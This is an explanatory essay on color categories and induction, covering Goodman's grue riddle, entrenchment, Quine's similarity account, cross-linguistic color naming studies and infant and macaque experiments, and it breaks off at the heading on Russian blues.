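# Color categories, differences between languages, and what text-trained models treat as natural kinds

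## Why the choice of categories matters for induction

Color categories are the groups, such as red, green and blue, into which people sort colors when they name them. The visible spectrum has no breaks, and languages divide the colors differently. Vietnamese speakers, for example, use one ordinary word, *xanh*, for what English speakers call green and blue. Psychologists and linguists study color categories to find out how much of human classification comes from language and how much from the eye. Philosophers are also interested in how these categories bear on induction, the step from examined cases to unexamined ones. Induction always relies on some category, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) used color words to argue that the evidence alone never determines which one to use.

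This old question also applies to large language models, computer programs that learn to predict the next word from an enormous body of writing. A text-trained model learns from writing without images, yet it uses color words fluently. A multilingual model learns those words from communities that divide colors differently. Which categories does it treat as natural kinds? Philosophers often reserve the term "natural kind" for real divisions in nature, such as the chemical elements. In the looser sense that matters for induction, a natural kind is any category that a person or a model treats as a sound basis for prediction, whether or not it marks such a division.

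### The riddle of the emeralds

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no argument can guarantee that induction won't mislead people. Goodman thought it pointless to keep looking for such a guarantee, and he observed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that deduction has none either. Logicians accept a rule because it agrees with the particular inferences they find valid, and they give up a particular inference when it breaks a rule they won't change. The remaining task for induction is similar, which is to state the rules that separate the inductions people accept from the ones they reject.

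The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses copper and third sons to show why it is hard to state a rule that separates good inductions from bad ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same form, so a rule based only on form would allow both or neither.

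Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and every one was green. She expects the next emerald to be green too. Goodman invents the word *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Nothing has to change color for these words to apply. A grue emerald that is first examined after *t* is a blue emerald.

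Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is green, and she examined each one before *t*, so every one is also grue. Her records therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald anyone examines after *t* will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. By changing the date or the second color, one can build endless predicates that fit all the evidence so far, and can get almost any prediction one likes.

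To project a predicate is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. Goodman called a predicate projectible when its examined instances support doing this. Almost everyone agrees that *green* is projectible and *grue* is not. The riddle is to explain what makes them different.

Most people first answer that *grue* is defined using a date. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, gave a careful version of this answer in 1947, replying to an early form of the puzzle. He suggested that purely qualitative predicates are projectible and that predicates defined only by particular places or times are not. Mixed cases like *grue* would need further study. Goodman's reply depends on a symmetry between the two vocabularies.

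| When examined | Word in ordinary English | Word in the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Before *t* | green | grue |
| Before *t* | blue | bleen |
| Not before *t* | green | bleen |
| Not before *t* | blue | grue |

An English speaker reads the table from left to right and has to mention a date to define *grue*. Someone brought up on *grue* and *bleen* would read it from right to left and have to mention the date to define *green*. For that speaker, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. This definition covers exactly the green things, because among things examined before *t* the grue ones are the green ones, and among all other things the bleen ones are. Whether a predicate mentions a time depends on which words one starts from, and so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, no purely syntactic or semantic test will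 separate predicates like *green* from predicates like *grue*.

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to break the symmetry between *green* and *grue* by appealing to how people apply the words. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue without knowing whether *t* has passed. This seems to be a real difference, at least for creatures with human eyes, but it doesn't explain why a word that people can apply without knowing the date should give truer predictions. It also doesn't help in choosing among ordinary color words. *Xanh* passes the test as easily as *green* does, and a category that is merely wider or shifted is very different from grue.

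### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was historical. People have projected *green* many times and *grue* almost never, and he called the predicate with the longer record of projection better entrenched.

A hypothesis such as "all emeralds are green" is supported if some examined cases fit it, violated if an examined case contradicts it, and exhausted once no cases remain to examine. People project the hypothesis when they adopt it while it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, which commits them to a claim about cases nobody has examined yet. Only projections that somebody actually made count towards entrenchment. Whenever a miner in the past expected the next emerald to be green, the emeralds already examined would have supported some grue-like prediction equally well, but nobody made that prediction, so it did not help entrench *grue*. Using a word without predicting anything doesn't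 count either, as when a poet describes the sea as green.

The record then decides conflicts. Suppose that two hypotheses have done equally well so far and disagree about some unexamined case. The one with the better entrenched predicates overrides its rival, provided that no conflicting hypothesis is better entrenched still. From this Goodman built three verdicts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in the wording of the book's later editions:

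- A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
- It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, exhausted, violated or overridden.
- It is nonprojectible if it and some rival are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

Before *t*, both emerald hypotheses are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, but they conflict over the next stone. *Green* has a much better record than *grue*, so "all emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue". The first hypothesis is therefore projectible and the second unprojectible. Goodman's third verdict applies when neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better record, in which case his rules license neither prediction.

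Strictly, entrenchment belongs to a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of. If it belonged to the word itself, a newly coined synonym for *green* would have no entrenchment at first, and neither would a new translation. Predicting that an emerald will be *vert*, in French, and predicting that it will be *green*, in English, would be treated as if they were rival hypotheses, although they are the same prediction. Goodman therefore credited each predicate with the past projections of every predicate true of the same things. Respelling *green* as "grue" would not change which predictions the theory supports, since the respelled word would still apply to the green things.

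This rule is hard to apply when several languages are involved. Past projections of *vert* add to the record of *green* only to the extent that the two words are true of the same things, and dictionary equivalents among color words often do not match exactly. *Xanh* is true of many things that are not green, so its past projections do not count as projections of *green*. The rule requires identical extensions, so it does not cover near matches, which are the usual case across languages.

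New terms need some other source of entrenchment, or science could never introduce a new category. Goodman allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from a related one. In his example, several bags from a stack turn out to hold marbles of a single color each, and someone then draws one red marble from another bag in the stack. The phrase "marble in this bag" has no past projections, but the more general term "bagful of marbles" may have many, and "every bagful in this stack is of one color" is well supported. That generalization supports the prediction that the rest of the new bag is red. An invented color word could in principle inherit entrenchment in the same way, if it belongs to a family of categories that people already project.

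A drawback of Goodman's answer is that it makes valid induction depend on how a community has used language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes projectibility, on his account, as "essentially a matter of what language we use and have used". If a people's ancestors had always projected *grue* and *bleen*, Goodman's rules would favor "all emeralds are grue" and lead them to expect blue emeralds after *t*. They would probably be wrong, but before *t* nobody could show them a fault in their evidence or in their use of the rules.

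Goodman accepted this. In his view, categories become the right ones through people's habit of projecting them. In a later essay he added that why some categories rather than others became entrenched does not matter for telling valid inductions from invalid ones. This fits his wider philosophy, in which there is no ready-made sorting of the world for a vocabulary to match. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, first published in 1965, that the theory fails to solve the riddle, like the earlier attempts that Goodman had rejected. Even a reader who thinks the theory's rules sort the cases correctly may want to know why *green* became entrenched in the first place. People could have begun with any number of categories, yet nearly everywhere they seem to have begun with ones that work.

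### Quine and the sense of similarity

W. V. Quine took up that question in "Natural Kinds" (1970). He proposed that people expect the next emerald to be green because green things seem similar to them. Two green emeralds are more similar than two grue emeralds would be if only one of them were green. On his account, projectible predicates are those that apply to things that are similar to each other.

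Quine took some such standard of similarity to be innate. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his illustration from animal learning. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If it did not already find some stimuli more alike than others, it could never form a habit, because nothing new would count as more of the same. Similarly, a child who learns the word *green* from a few examples has to guess by induction which other things the word covers. The guess usually succeeds because the child's spacing of qualities is close to that of adults. So some spacing of qualities must come before the record of use that Goodman relied on.

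In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine attributes the spacing to natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people's simple inductions to succeed. The spacing changes as a person grows up, and in science it gives way to theoretical standards, under which two things are similar insofar as one could take the other's place in the workings of nature as science describes them. In one of Quine's examples, an untrained observer groups the marsupial mouse with ordinary mice, while a zoologist puts it closer to the kangaroo. Replying to readers, the blogger thought Quine was roughly right but suspected that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity rather than the standards themselves.

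A color category can be a good basis for prediction when an animal is looking for food, because ripe and unripe fruit differ in color. It can be a poor one in physics and chemistry, which hardly ever need to sort things by color. Quine wrote that "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." *Simple Colours* (2009), a philosophical paper that starts from this line, reports that most philosophers would accept at least the second half.

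This goes further than entrenchment in explaining why people project *green*, but it has a gap as a justification for doing so. If *t* is still in the future, an ancestor disposed to expect grue things would have survived and reproduced exactly as well as one disposed to expect green things. The two dispositions have led to the same behavior up to now, so natural selection could not have favored either over the other. Quine was untroubled by such complaints. He said he was using science to explain a fact about people, not trying to prove induction sound from outside science.

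Similarity is also too weak to define a category by itself. Quine tried several definitions of a kind in terms of similarity. One counts as red anything that resembles a model red object more than a chosen non-red object does. But overall resemblance also depends on shape and size, so a yellow pepper may resemble a red pepper more than an orange does, which reveals little about redness. Another definition requires that the members of a kind all be more similar to one another than any outsider is to all of them. Goodman had already found the problem with this definition. A collection of all the red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things can pass the test, because any two members share at least one of the three features, but nobody would call it a kind. Quine concluded that similarity and kind vary together and that neither can be used to define the other.

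Similarity among colors is a matter of degree, and a series of samples can run from green to blue in steps too small to see. Two communities could agree about every similarity in the series and still put the boundary between green and blue in different places, or draw none. So Quine's view is compatible with differences in naming, and Goodman's with a shared sense of similarity. Their views differ on how somebody who learns a new fact about one sample guesses which others it holds for. If the innate spacing of colors guides the guesses, speakers of different languages should guess much alike. If the community's record of projection guides them, they should follow the categories of each speaker's language, at least near the disputed boundaries.

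A text-trained model begins without the spacing of qualities that Quine described. If it develops a similar one, that spacing must come from the text, perhaps with help from the network's design.

### Naming, similarity and projection

The dispute is about projection, but most of the available data on color, from people and from models, concern names or similarities. These are easy to confuse. An English speaker calls both navy and sky blue "blue", but she can see that they are very different colors. If she learns that a navy dye fades in sunlight, we can't tell from the shared name or the visible difference whether she will expect a sky-blue dye to fade too.

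Evidence about naming is the simplest to collect. Researchers show people standard color samples, called chips, and ask them to name each one. Many studies use the same 330 chips from the Munsell system. Giving each chip its most frequent name produces a naming map, which divides the chips into groups. Researchers can also get a naming map from a model by describing each chip in words or numbers instead of showing it.

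To compare two naming maps, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index, a score for how well two divisions of the same items agree. It ignores the names themselves and looks at pairs of items: does each division put the two together, or keep them apart? Suppose that six chips run from green to blue, and that one group of speakers splits them three and three while another splits them two and four, so that they disagree about a single chip. Of the fifteen possible pairs, both groups put four together and keep six apart, which makes ten agreements out of fifteen, or 0.67. But some of that agreement would come about by luck. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would lead both divisions to put 2.8 of the pairs together on average. The index subtracts this from the observed four and divides by the largest possible excess over chance, taking as the maximum the average number of pairs that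 each division puts together, here 6.5:

(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

Identical divisions score 1, chance agreement scores 0, and agreement worse than chance scores below 0. The score depends only on how the colors are grouped, so the formula can compare an English naming map directly with a Vietnamese one.

Determining how similar colors are requires judgments or measurements on pairs of them. For human vision, researchers can use CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. It gives each color three coordinates, one for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The straight-line distance between two colors approximates the difference people see. The approximation is better for small differences than for large ones, and it is uneven in the blues.

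For a model, similarity usually means closeness between vectors. The model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. It then adjusts every vector in a series of layers based on the surrounding text, so *green* has a different vector at the end of "she painted the door green" than at the end of "the traffic light turned green". The model uses the last layer's output to compute the probability of each possible next word. Researchers can compare two vectors at any layer by measuring how closely their directions match, and the result may change from layer to layer.

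A model's vectors and the CIELAB coordinates have no axes in common, so researchers compare the pattern of similarities in each. They compute the similarity of every pair of colors in both systems, then compare the two sets of similarities, typically with a rank correlation. All 330 chips give 54,285 pairs. A high correlation means that colors close together in one system tend to be close together in the other. But much of it can come from broad contrasts such as light against dark, and two systems that agree on those may still disagree about where green ends.

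Testing projection requires a separate experiment. The researcher has to introduce a property that people or models have no prior beliefs about, say that one color has it, and ask which other colors share it. If a chip with the same name is also closer in appearance, a preference for it could come from either the name or the appearance. In a cleaner design, the researcher uses two chips at equal CIELAB distance from the first, one on the same side of a naming boundary and one across it. The researcher then repeats the test with speakers whose language puts the boundary elsewhere, since English speakers alone might be responding to something in human vision that happens to coincide with the English boundary.

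Counting words in a body of text can't replace such a test, because Goodman's measure depends on how often people have used *green* to make predictions, not on how often they have written the word.

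## How the world's languages divide the colors

Color names show which categories a language gives its speakers for projecting a new property, but not how far they would project it. Researchers have recorded these names in well over a hundred languages, usually with the 330 Munsell chips or a very similar set. Much of this work goes back to the claim that the main color words in all languages come from a single short list.

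### From 20 languages to 110

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay made that claim in *Basic Color Terms* (1969), after studying 20 languages. Kay and Cook describe the interviews in *World Color Survey*. With no colors in view, the interviewer first asked questions to find the language's basic color terms, the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker could name any color. The interviewer then brought out a board of 329 chips, which showed 40 hues at eight levels of lightness plus nine shades from black to white. For each basic term, the speaker marked on a clear overlay all the chips the term could name and picked the best example.

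Berlin and Kay relied mostly on the best examples of each color term. They concluded that languages draw their basic terms from eleven universal categories, which English calls white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. Languages with few basic terms use only some of these categories and, according to Berlin and Kay, add the others in a partly fixed order. In their order, a language with two basic terms has black and white, and the third term is red. Yellow and green come next, then blue, then brown, then the remaining four.

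"Black" and "white" are misleading labels for the first pair, because in a two-term language one word covers black, green and blue, and the other covers white, red and yellow. A revision that Kay and others published in 2009 describes the order as a series of splits in broad categories like these. White separates from red and yellow first. In some languages, yellow then separates from red while one word still covers black, green and blue. In others, black separates before yellow does, leaving one word for green and blue. The revised order stops at six terms, one each for white, black, red, yellow, green and blue.

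Critics soon found fault with Berlin and Kay's sample. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, concede that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies and that most were represented by one speaker. Every speaker lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and also spoke English, so English could have produced some of the agreement. Berlin and Kay had also judged by eye whether categories from different languages clustered together, and people often see clusters in randomly scattered points. The anthropologist John Lucy thought the method guaranteed its result. When a category turns up, he wrote, "it is really the investigator who decides which 'color' it will count as".

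The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to these complaints. Linguist-missionaries collected color names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, in the places where people spoke them. They looked for monolingual speakers but couldn't always find them. They showed each speaker the 330 chips one at a time in a fixed, scrambled order and asked for each one's name, without first settling on a list of basic terms.

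Kay and Regier used these data to replace judgment by eye with a statistical test. They located the center of each color term in CIELAB, measured the distance from each term to the nearest term in every other language, and added up the distances. A small total means that the languages put their categories in similar places. To find out what chance would produce, they rotated each language's whole set of terms around the hue circle by a random amount, which kept the spacing of the terms within a language but destroyed any alignment between languages. They did this 1,000 times, and the real total was smaller than every scrambled total. The same method showed that the survey's terms lie closer to those of Berlin and Kay's 20 languages than chance would predict, even after the researchers removed the three unwritten languages from the 20.

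The objection about industrialized languages therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. But the test concerns the centers of categories and provides much less evidence about their edges. Kay and Regier note that boundaries can differ significantly, as they do between English and Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. They also found a cluster of centers between English green and English blue, probably because most of the surveyed languages have a single word covering both. *Xanh* would be ordinary in this sample, and English is unusual in separating the two colors.

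Speakers of the same language also disagree about color categories. According to Kay and Cook, a small number of naming patterns recur across the surveyed languages, and the speakers of a language rarely all follow the same one. People's choices of the best red, yellow, green or blue vary much more within a language than the averages vary between languages. Naming maps don't show this disagreement. It is also awkward for Goodman, who credited past projections to a predicate's extension as if a community agreed on that extension.

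### Eleven categories, or 47

The number eleven depends on what counts as a basic term. Berlin and Kay excluded words that name a typical object, such as a wine or a fish, and words for shades of another basic color. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied these rules to French. An earlier study that selected terms only by how well speakers agreed on them had included *bordeaux* (burgundy) and *saumon* (salmon). Jraissati and Douven removed both, even though French speakers agreed about *saumon*, and the resulting naming map looked much like those for the languages of other industrialized societies.

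In *Colour in Translation*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) showed people 600 colors, including dull ones as well as the most saturated, and let them answer with any name they liked, including phrases such as "light blue". Speakers of American English, British English, French and Greek typed their answers online. In Namibia, 55 Himba speakers sat in tents in front of calibrated tablets and named the colors aloud.

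To count the categories, the researchers trained a statistical model on each language's answers and used it to predict the most likely name at 7,072 evenly spaced points in a color space. They called a name indispensable if it was the most likely one at four or more points. Together, the indispensable names are enough to name every color in the space. The researchers compared four versions of the model and preferred the one that best matched people's answers, but the counts from all four are informative.

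| Language | Participants | Indispensable names, preferred model | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 598 | 47 | 32–47 |
| British English | 600 | 32 | 29–36 |
| Greek | 527 | 32 | 32–34 |
| French | 153 | 27 | 18–27 |
| Himba | 55 | 7 | 6–7 |

The gap between Himba and the European languages appears under every model, but the gap between British and American English depends on which model is chosen. One of the rejected models gives British English 34 names and American English 32. The counts are larger than Berlin and Kay's partly because they include indispensable names for shades of other colors, such as *navy blue*. Even on the standard chips, though, Mylonas and colleagues needed 18 British English names: the usual eleven plus peach, cream, mustard, turquoise, teal, lilac and maroon.

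Himba speakers use one word, *burou*, where American English has nine indispensable names, from *navy blue* and *sky blue* to *teal* and *aqua*. Because they have few color words, Himba speakers agree on what to call a color far more often than American English speakers do. Greek divides the same region into *galazio* for light blue and *ble* for dark blue, both basic terms. *Burou* and *blue* apply to different things, as do *xanh* and *green*, so the words in each pair can't share entrenchment.

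### Efficient naming

Unrelated languages could have similar color categories because the categories are built into human vision. Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed another explanation in 2007, building on a suggestion by Kimberly Jameson and Roy D'Andrade. The space of colors that people can see has an irregular shape. In CIELAB, the most saturated yellows and reds lie farther from gray than the most saturated greens and blues. If speakers want each word to cover colors that look alike, this shape makes some divisions better than others.

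Regier, Kay and Khetarpal gave every possible division of the color chips a score, and Jraissati and Douven set out its formula. Two chips at a CIELAB distance *d* have a similarity of exp(−0.001 × *d*²), which is 0.90 for chips 10 units apart and 0.08 for chips 50 units apart. Each pair of chips with the same name adds its similarity to the score, and each pair with different names adds one minus its similarity. A computer started with a random division into a fixed number of categories and moved one chip at a time to the category that raised the score most, until the division stopped changing. For three, four, five and six categories, the best divisions looked very much like naming maps from the World Color Survey.

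The three researchers also shifted real naming maps around the hue circle and scored the shifted copies. Most languages' maps scored highest in their original position. Kay and Regier had used rotation to test whether languages line up with each other, whereas these researchers used it to test whether each language lines up with the shape of color space.

The score does worse with larger vocabularies. When Jraissati and Douven searched for the best division into eleven categories, the result had no red category. Its orange and dark purple categories split the chips that French speakers call *rouge*, and it had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French speakers include in *vert* or *bleu*. The score also doesn't determine how many color words a language should have, because the researcher fixes that number in advance.

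Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, dealt with the number of words by adding a cost for complexity. They used a general method from information theory, the information bottleneck. Their efficient naming system is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

- U is the color itself.
- M is what the speaker has in mind after seeing a chip. The speaker can't be sure of the exact shade, so M is a blurred region of CIELAB centered on the chip.
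- W is the word. A naming system gives the probability of each word for each meaning, so two words can compete for the same chip.
- I(M;W) is the complexity of the system, measured as the number of bits of information that the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.
- I(W;U) is the accuracy, the number of bits that the word gives a listener about the color.
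- β is the weight on accuracy. A higher β favors more detailed systems.

Suppose there are only four colors, dark green, light green, dark blue and light blue, and that speakers need to mention each equally often. A system with one word for all four colors carries 0 bits, a system with two words that cover two colors each carries 1 bit, and a system with a word for each color carries 2 bits. If speakers always know exactly which color they have seen, accuracy equals complexity in every system, so all the systems tie when β is 1, and the four-word system is best at any higher value.

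The choice of categories matters when speakers are unsure which color they are seeing. Suppose a speaker who sees one of the colors assigns a 90 percent probability to that color and 10 percent to the other shade of the same hue. The last column of the table uses β = 1.03, and the lowest total is best.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy without blur (bits) | Accuracy with blur (bits) | Total with blur |
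|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, for green and blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Two words, for dark and light | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Four words | 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 0.42 |

The words for green and blue are more accurate than the words for dark and light at the same complexity, because they group the colors that speakers tend to confuse. Using four words adds one bit of complexity but only about half a bit of accuracy. Of these four systems, the four-word one is best only when β is above 1.88.

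Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the World Color Survey and to English. Each language came close to the theoretical limit for some value of β, and the fitted values were all slightly above 1, averaging 1.03. They also made 39 rotated copies of each naming system, one for each of the other positions on the 40-step hue circle. In 93 percent of the languages the real system did better than all 39, and in the rest it did better than most of them.

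The finding that languages name colors with close to the greatest possible efficiency depends partly on an assumption about how often people need to talk about each color. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated those needs from the naming data, which risks circularity, so they tested the result on languages left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that people need every color chip equally often, the languages still came fairly close to the limit, but the predicted categories matched the real ones much less well. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that communicative need shapes color naming. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that perception matters as well.

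As β rises, the efficient system gains categories in roughly Berlin and Kay's order. A new category starts out weak, in a region where speakers disagree about names, and then strengthens. Agarabi, in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, in Ivory Coast, both have six main categories, but Dyimini speakers agree on a blue category that is only beginning to emerge in Agarabi. The formula fails most clearly at the start of the sequence, where it produces a yellow category before black, white and red. The simplest real systems have black, white and red but no dominant yellow.

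On this account, languages should divide colors similarly because everyone's color space has much the same shape, but there is still plenty of room for them to differ. Small changes in β produce different numbers of categories, and quite different divisions into the same number of categories can score almost equally well. Jraissati and Douven's computer search for the best three categories often returned a yellow-green category in place of red, with only a slightly lower score. The differences between real languages therefore aren't necessarily mistakes that pressure for efficiency will eventually remove. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) cites similar findings on words for kin, containers, seasons and numbers, which suggests that color is not a special case.

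This partly answers the question Goodman set aside, why some categories became entrenched and others didn't. It helps explain why languages have words like *green* and *xanh* but hardly ever a word that covers yellow and blue and skips the colors between them. It doesn't solve the riddle itself, because before *t*, people who said "grue" for every green chip would have had exactly the same naming map as English speakers, and the same efficiency. Also, a word that efficiently tells a listener which color someone saw isn't necessarily good for predicting which dyes will fade.

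### Color categories before language

If people have color categories before they have color words, a community's habits can't be the only source of those categories. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) looked for such categories in babies four to six months old, using 14 hues of equal lightness from the World Color Survey chips. Each baby saw one hue over eight trials and then a new one (*Infants look longer at colours that adults like*). Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, so a baby who doesn't prefer the new hue is treating it as more of the same. The study tested 13 pairs of hues, each on a separate group of babies, with 179 infants in total according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*.

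The babies' responses divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Distance in CIELAB did not predict which pairs they told apart, so they weren't simply noticing the larger differences. Their divisions matched common ones in the survey's languages, and several of the boundaries fell where the eye's signals to the brain change from one type to another. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues found another sign of early categories when they recorded blood flow in the brains of babies aged five to seven months (*Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, a 2016 conference abstract). Activity toward the back and sides of the brain rose more when a display alternated between green and blue than between two greens, although the CIELAB difference was the same.

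If babies everywhere divide hues this way, a child who grows up with Vietnamese learns a single word for green and blue, two of the categories she started with. The early categories would make some color vocabularies easier to learn, but they wouldn't determine which one a community develops.

Monkeys offer a harder test than infants, because even a four-month-old has spent its life among people and their colored things. Macaques see color almost exactly as humans do but have no language. In *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues, from Bevil Conway's group at the US National Eye Institute, trained four macaques to match colors from memory. In each trial, a monkey saw one of 64 hues for three quarters of a second, waited a little less than a second, and then chose one of four options by looking at it. It got a reward only for choosing the identical color. The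 mistakes across 209,456 trials show how the monkeys remember colors. If a monkey has a category centered on a certain green, it should mistake nearby colors for that green more often than it mistakes that green for nearby colors.

Garside and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had no color categories in common. The monkeys had seemed to share two, centered on peach and teal, but uneven spacing between the hues explained their shared mistakes better. The 64 hues were evenly spaced only according to CIELUV, a relative of CIELAB. Where hues are closer together than the formula implies, a monkey will confuse them more often, but equally in both directions, and this can look like a category. One monkey did have a category of its own, a pea green, which suggests that the method could have found shared ones. However, this evidence comes from a single animal, which also had a small blind area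 from damage to its visual cortex.

When the researchers applied the same analysis to three sets of human data, they found real categories alongside the unevenness. They consider language a plausible reason for the difference, though monkeys and people differ in many other ways. The comparison is also imperfect because most of the human data came from a version of the task in which people chose from a continuous ring of colors and weren't rewarded for exact matches. In addition, the colors had to be equally light and saturated, so the set lacked a good red or a good yellow, two of the colors for which one would most expect innate categories.

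The infant and macaque results conflict over whether vision alone produces shared color categories, and neither settles the question. They conflict much less over similarity. The monkeys mostly confused neighboring hues, so they ordered colors by similarity even without shared category boundaries. Quine's innate spacing of qualities requires only this ordering.

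## Whether speakers of different languages generalize differently

The best-known experiments on language and color measured how easily people learn a grouping of colors, how quickly they tell two shades apart, and how their color words change when they learn a second language. They did not directly test whether speakers of two languages who learned something new about one color would extend it to the same other colors.

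### Learning a boundary in Berinmo and English

In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested the Dani, a farming people of western New Guinea who reportedly had only two basic color terms. She concluded that they remembered colors much as Americans did, and that they learned and recognized the best examples of the English categories more easily than other colors, which would mean that vocabulary makes little difference. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tried to repeat her experiments with speakers of Berinmo, which has five basic terms. The best examples had no advantage in learning, and they had none in recognition once the researchers controlled for response bias, people's tendency to favor certain answers whatever they had seen. Davidoff (2001) adds that two analyses of Rosch's memory data gave conflicting answers, and that the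 Dani did extremely poorly on her other tasks.

The Berinmo word *wor* centers on yellow and extends into English green, while *nol* covers much of green, blue and bluish purple. The boundary between them therefore runs through English green, and Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue. The researchers asked monolingual Berinmo speakers from three villages, and a group of English speakers, to learn several ways of dividing colors into two categories. Davidoff reports which divisions each group found easier to learn.

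| Divisions compared | English speakers | Berinmo speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Green from blue, or an arbitrary split within green | Green from blue was easier | No difference |
| Yellow from green, or *wor* from *nol* | Yellow from green was easier | *Wor* from *nol* was easier |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing projection. Someone learning a division has to guess where the next chip belongs, and the division is easy to learn if the guesses are right. The Berinmo speakers seem to have based their guesses on their own color words. They had no advantage in learning to divide green from blue, even though Skelton and colleagues found that babies already separate those two colors. If Berinmo babies do so too, the early division no longer helped these adults.

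Still, ease of learning is an indirect measure of how people generalize. A Berinmo speaker might learn the division quickly by silently naming each chip and remembering that the *nol* ones go together, without expecting *nol* things to share anything else, such as taste or hardness.

The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. Shown three chips at equal perceptual distances, English speakers judged two chips from the same side of the green–blue boundary to be more similar, but not two from the same side of the boundary between *nol* and *wor*. Berinmo speakers showed the effect only at the *nol*–*wor* boundary. In a memory test, each group recognized a chip better when the alternative lay across a boundary in its own language.

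The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized similarity tasks of this kind in 1994. He imagined a participant who can't tell what the experimenter wants and puts two chips together because they have the same name, for lack of a better reason. This is a serious objection to using such tasks to show that language changes how colors look. It matters less for projection, because a researcher would want to detect whether people fall back on the name when nothing else decides. But a participant who is guessing what the experimenter wants may not be making a prediction about the world.

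Berinmo speakers are also a very small and remote community, so Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues, in *Color categories*, repeated the work with the Himba of northern Namibia. Himba has five basic terms that cover ranges similar to the Berinmo ones, but its speakers live in open desert and scrubland instead of shaded forest. The boundary effects differed even between these two languages. In one memory test, 22 Himba speakers saw a pale chip for five seconds, waited thirty seconds, and tried to pick it out of forty chips. Those who had used more distinct descriptions when naming the chips also remembered more of them. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.47 among Berinmo speakers and 0.08 among English speakers. Some people may have paid closer attention in both tasks, but that wouldn't explain the much weaker correlation among English speakers.

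None of this requires speakers of different languages to see colors differently. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* treats remembering a color as a kind of inference in which people combine an imprecise memory of the shade with what they know about its category. The less precise the memory, the more the category contributes. By that reasoning, categories could matter even more in projection, because someone asked about a new property has no memory of the answer. This is an extrapolation that the memory experiments can't confirm.

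### The universalist reply

Researchers who believe in universal color categories answered that Berinmo is less unusual than it looks. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, proposed that languages share a small set of best examples and that boundaries vary because each language uses only some of them. They tested this with a simple model that centers a bell-shaped distribution in CIELAB on the best example of each color term, then gives every chip the name whose distribution is highest at that chip's position. Only the widths of the distributions can be adjusted.

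The model predicted the names of 90 percent of the chips when it used the best examples that Berinmo speakers chose, and still predicted 84 percent when it used the most popular choices from the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. Regier and his coauthors acknowledge that a model with five adjustable widths ought to fit five categories reasonably well. They also note that Yaminahua, spoken in Peru, has boundaries much like the Berinmo ones, which would be surprising if every community drew its boundaries as it pleased.

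Kay and Regier's (2007) reply, *Color naming universals*, concerns where color categories come from. They argue that the other side had treated the question of whether color naming is mostly a local convention as the same as whether differences in naming come with differences in thought. The answer could be no to the first and yes to the second. Even if the boundary between the Berinmo terms *wor* and *nol* follows from best examples that people everywhere share, Berinmo speakers could still use that boundary where English speakers use a different one.

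### Russian blues

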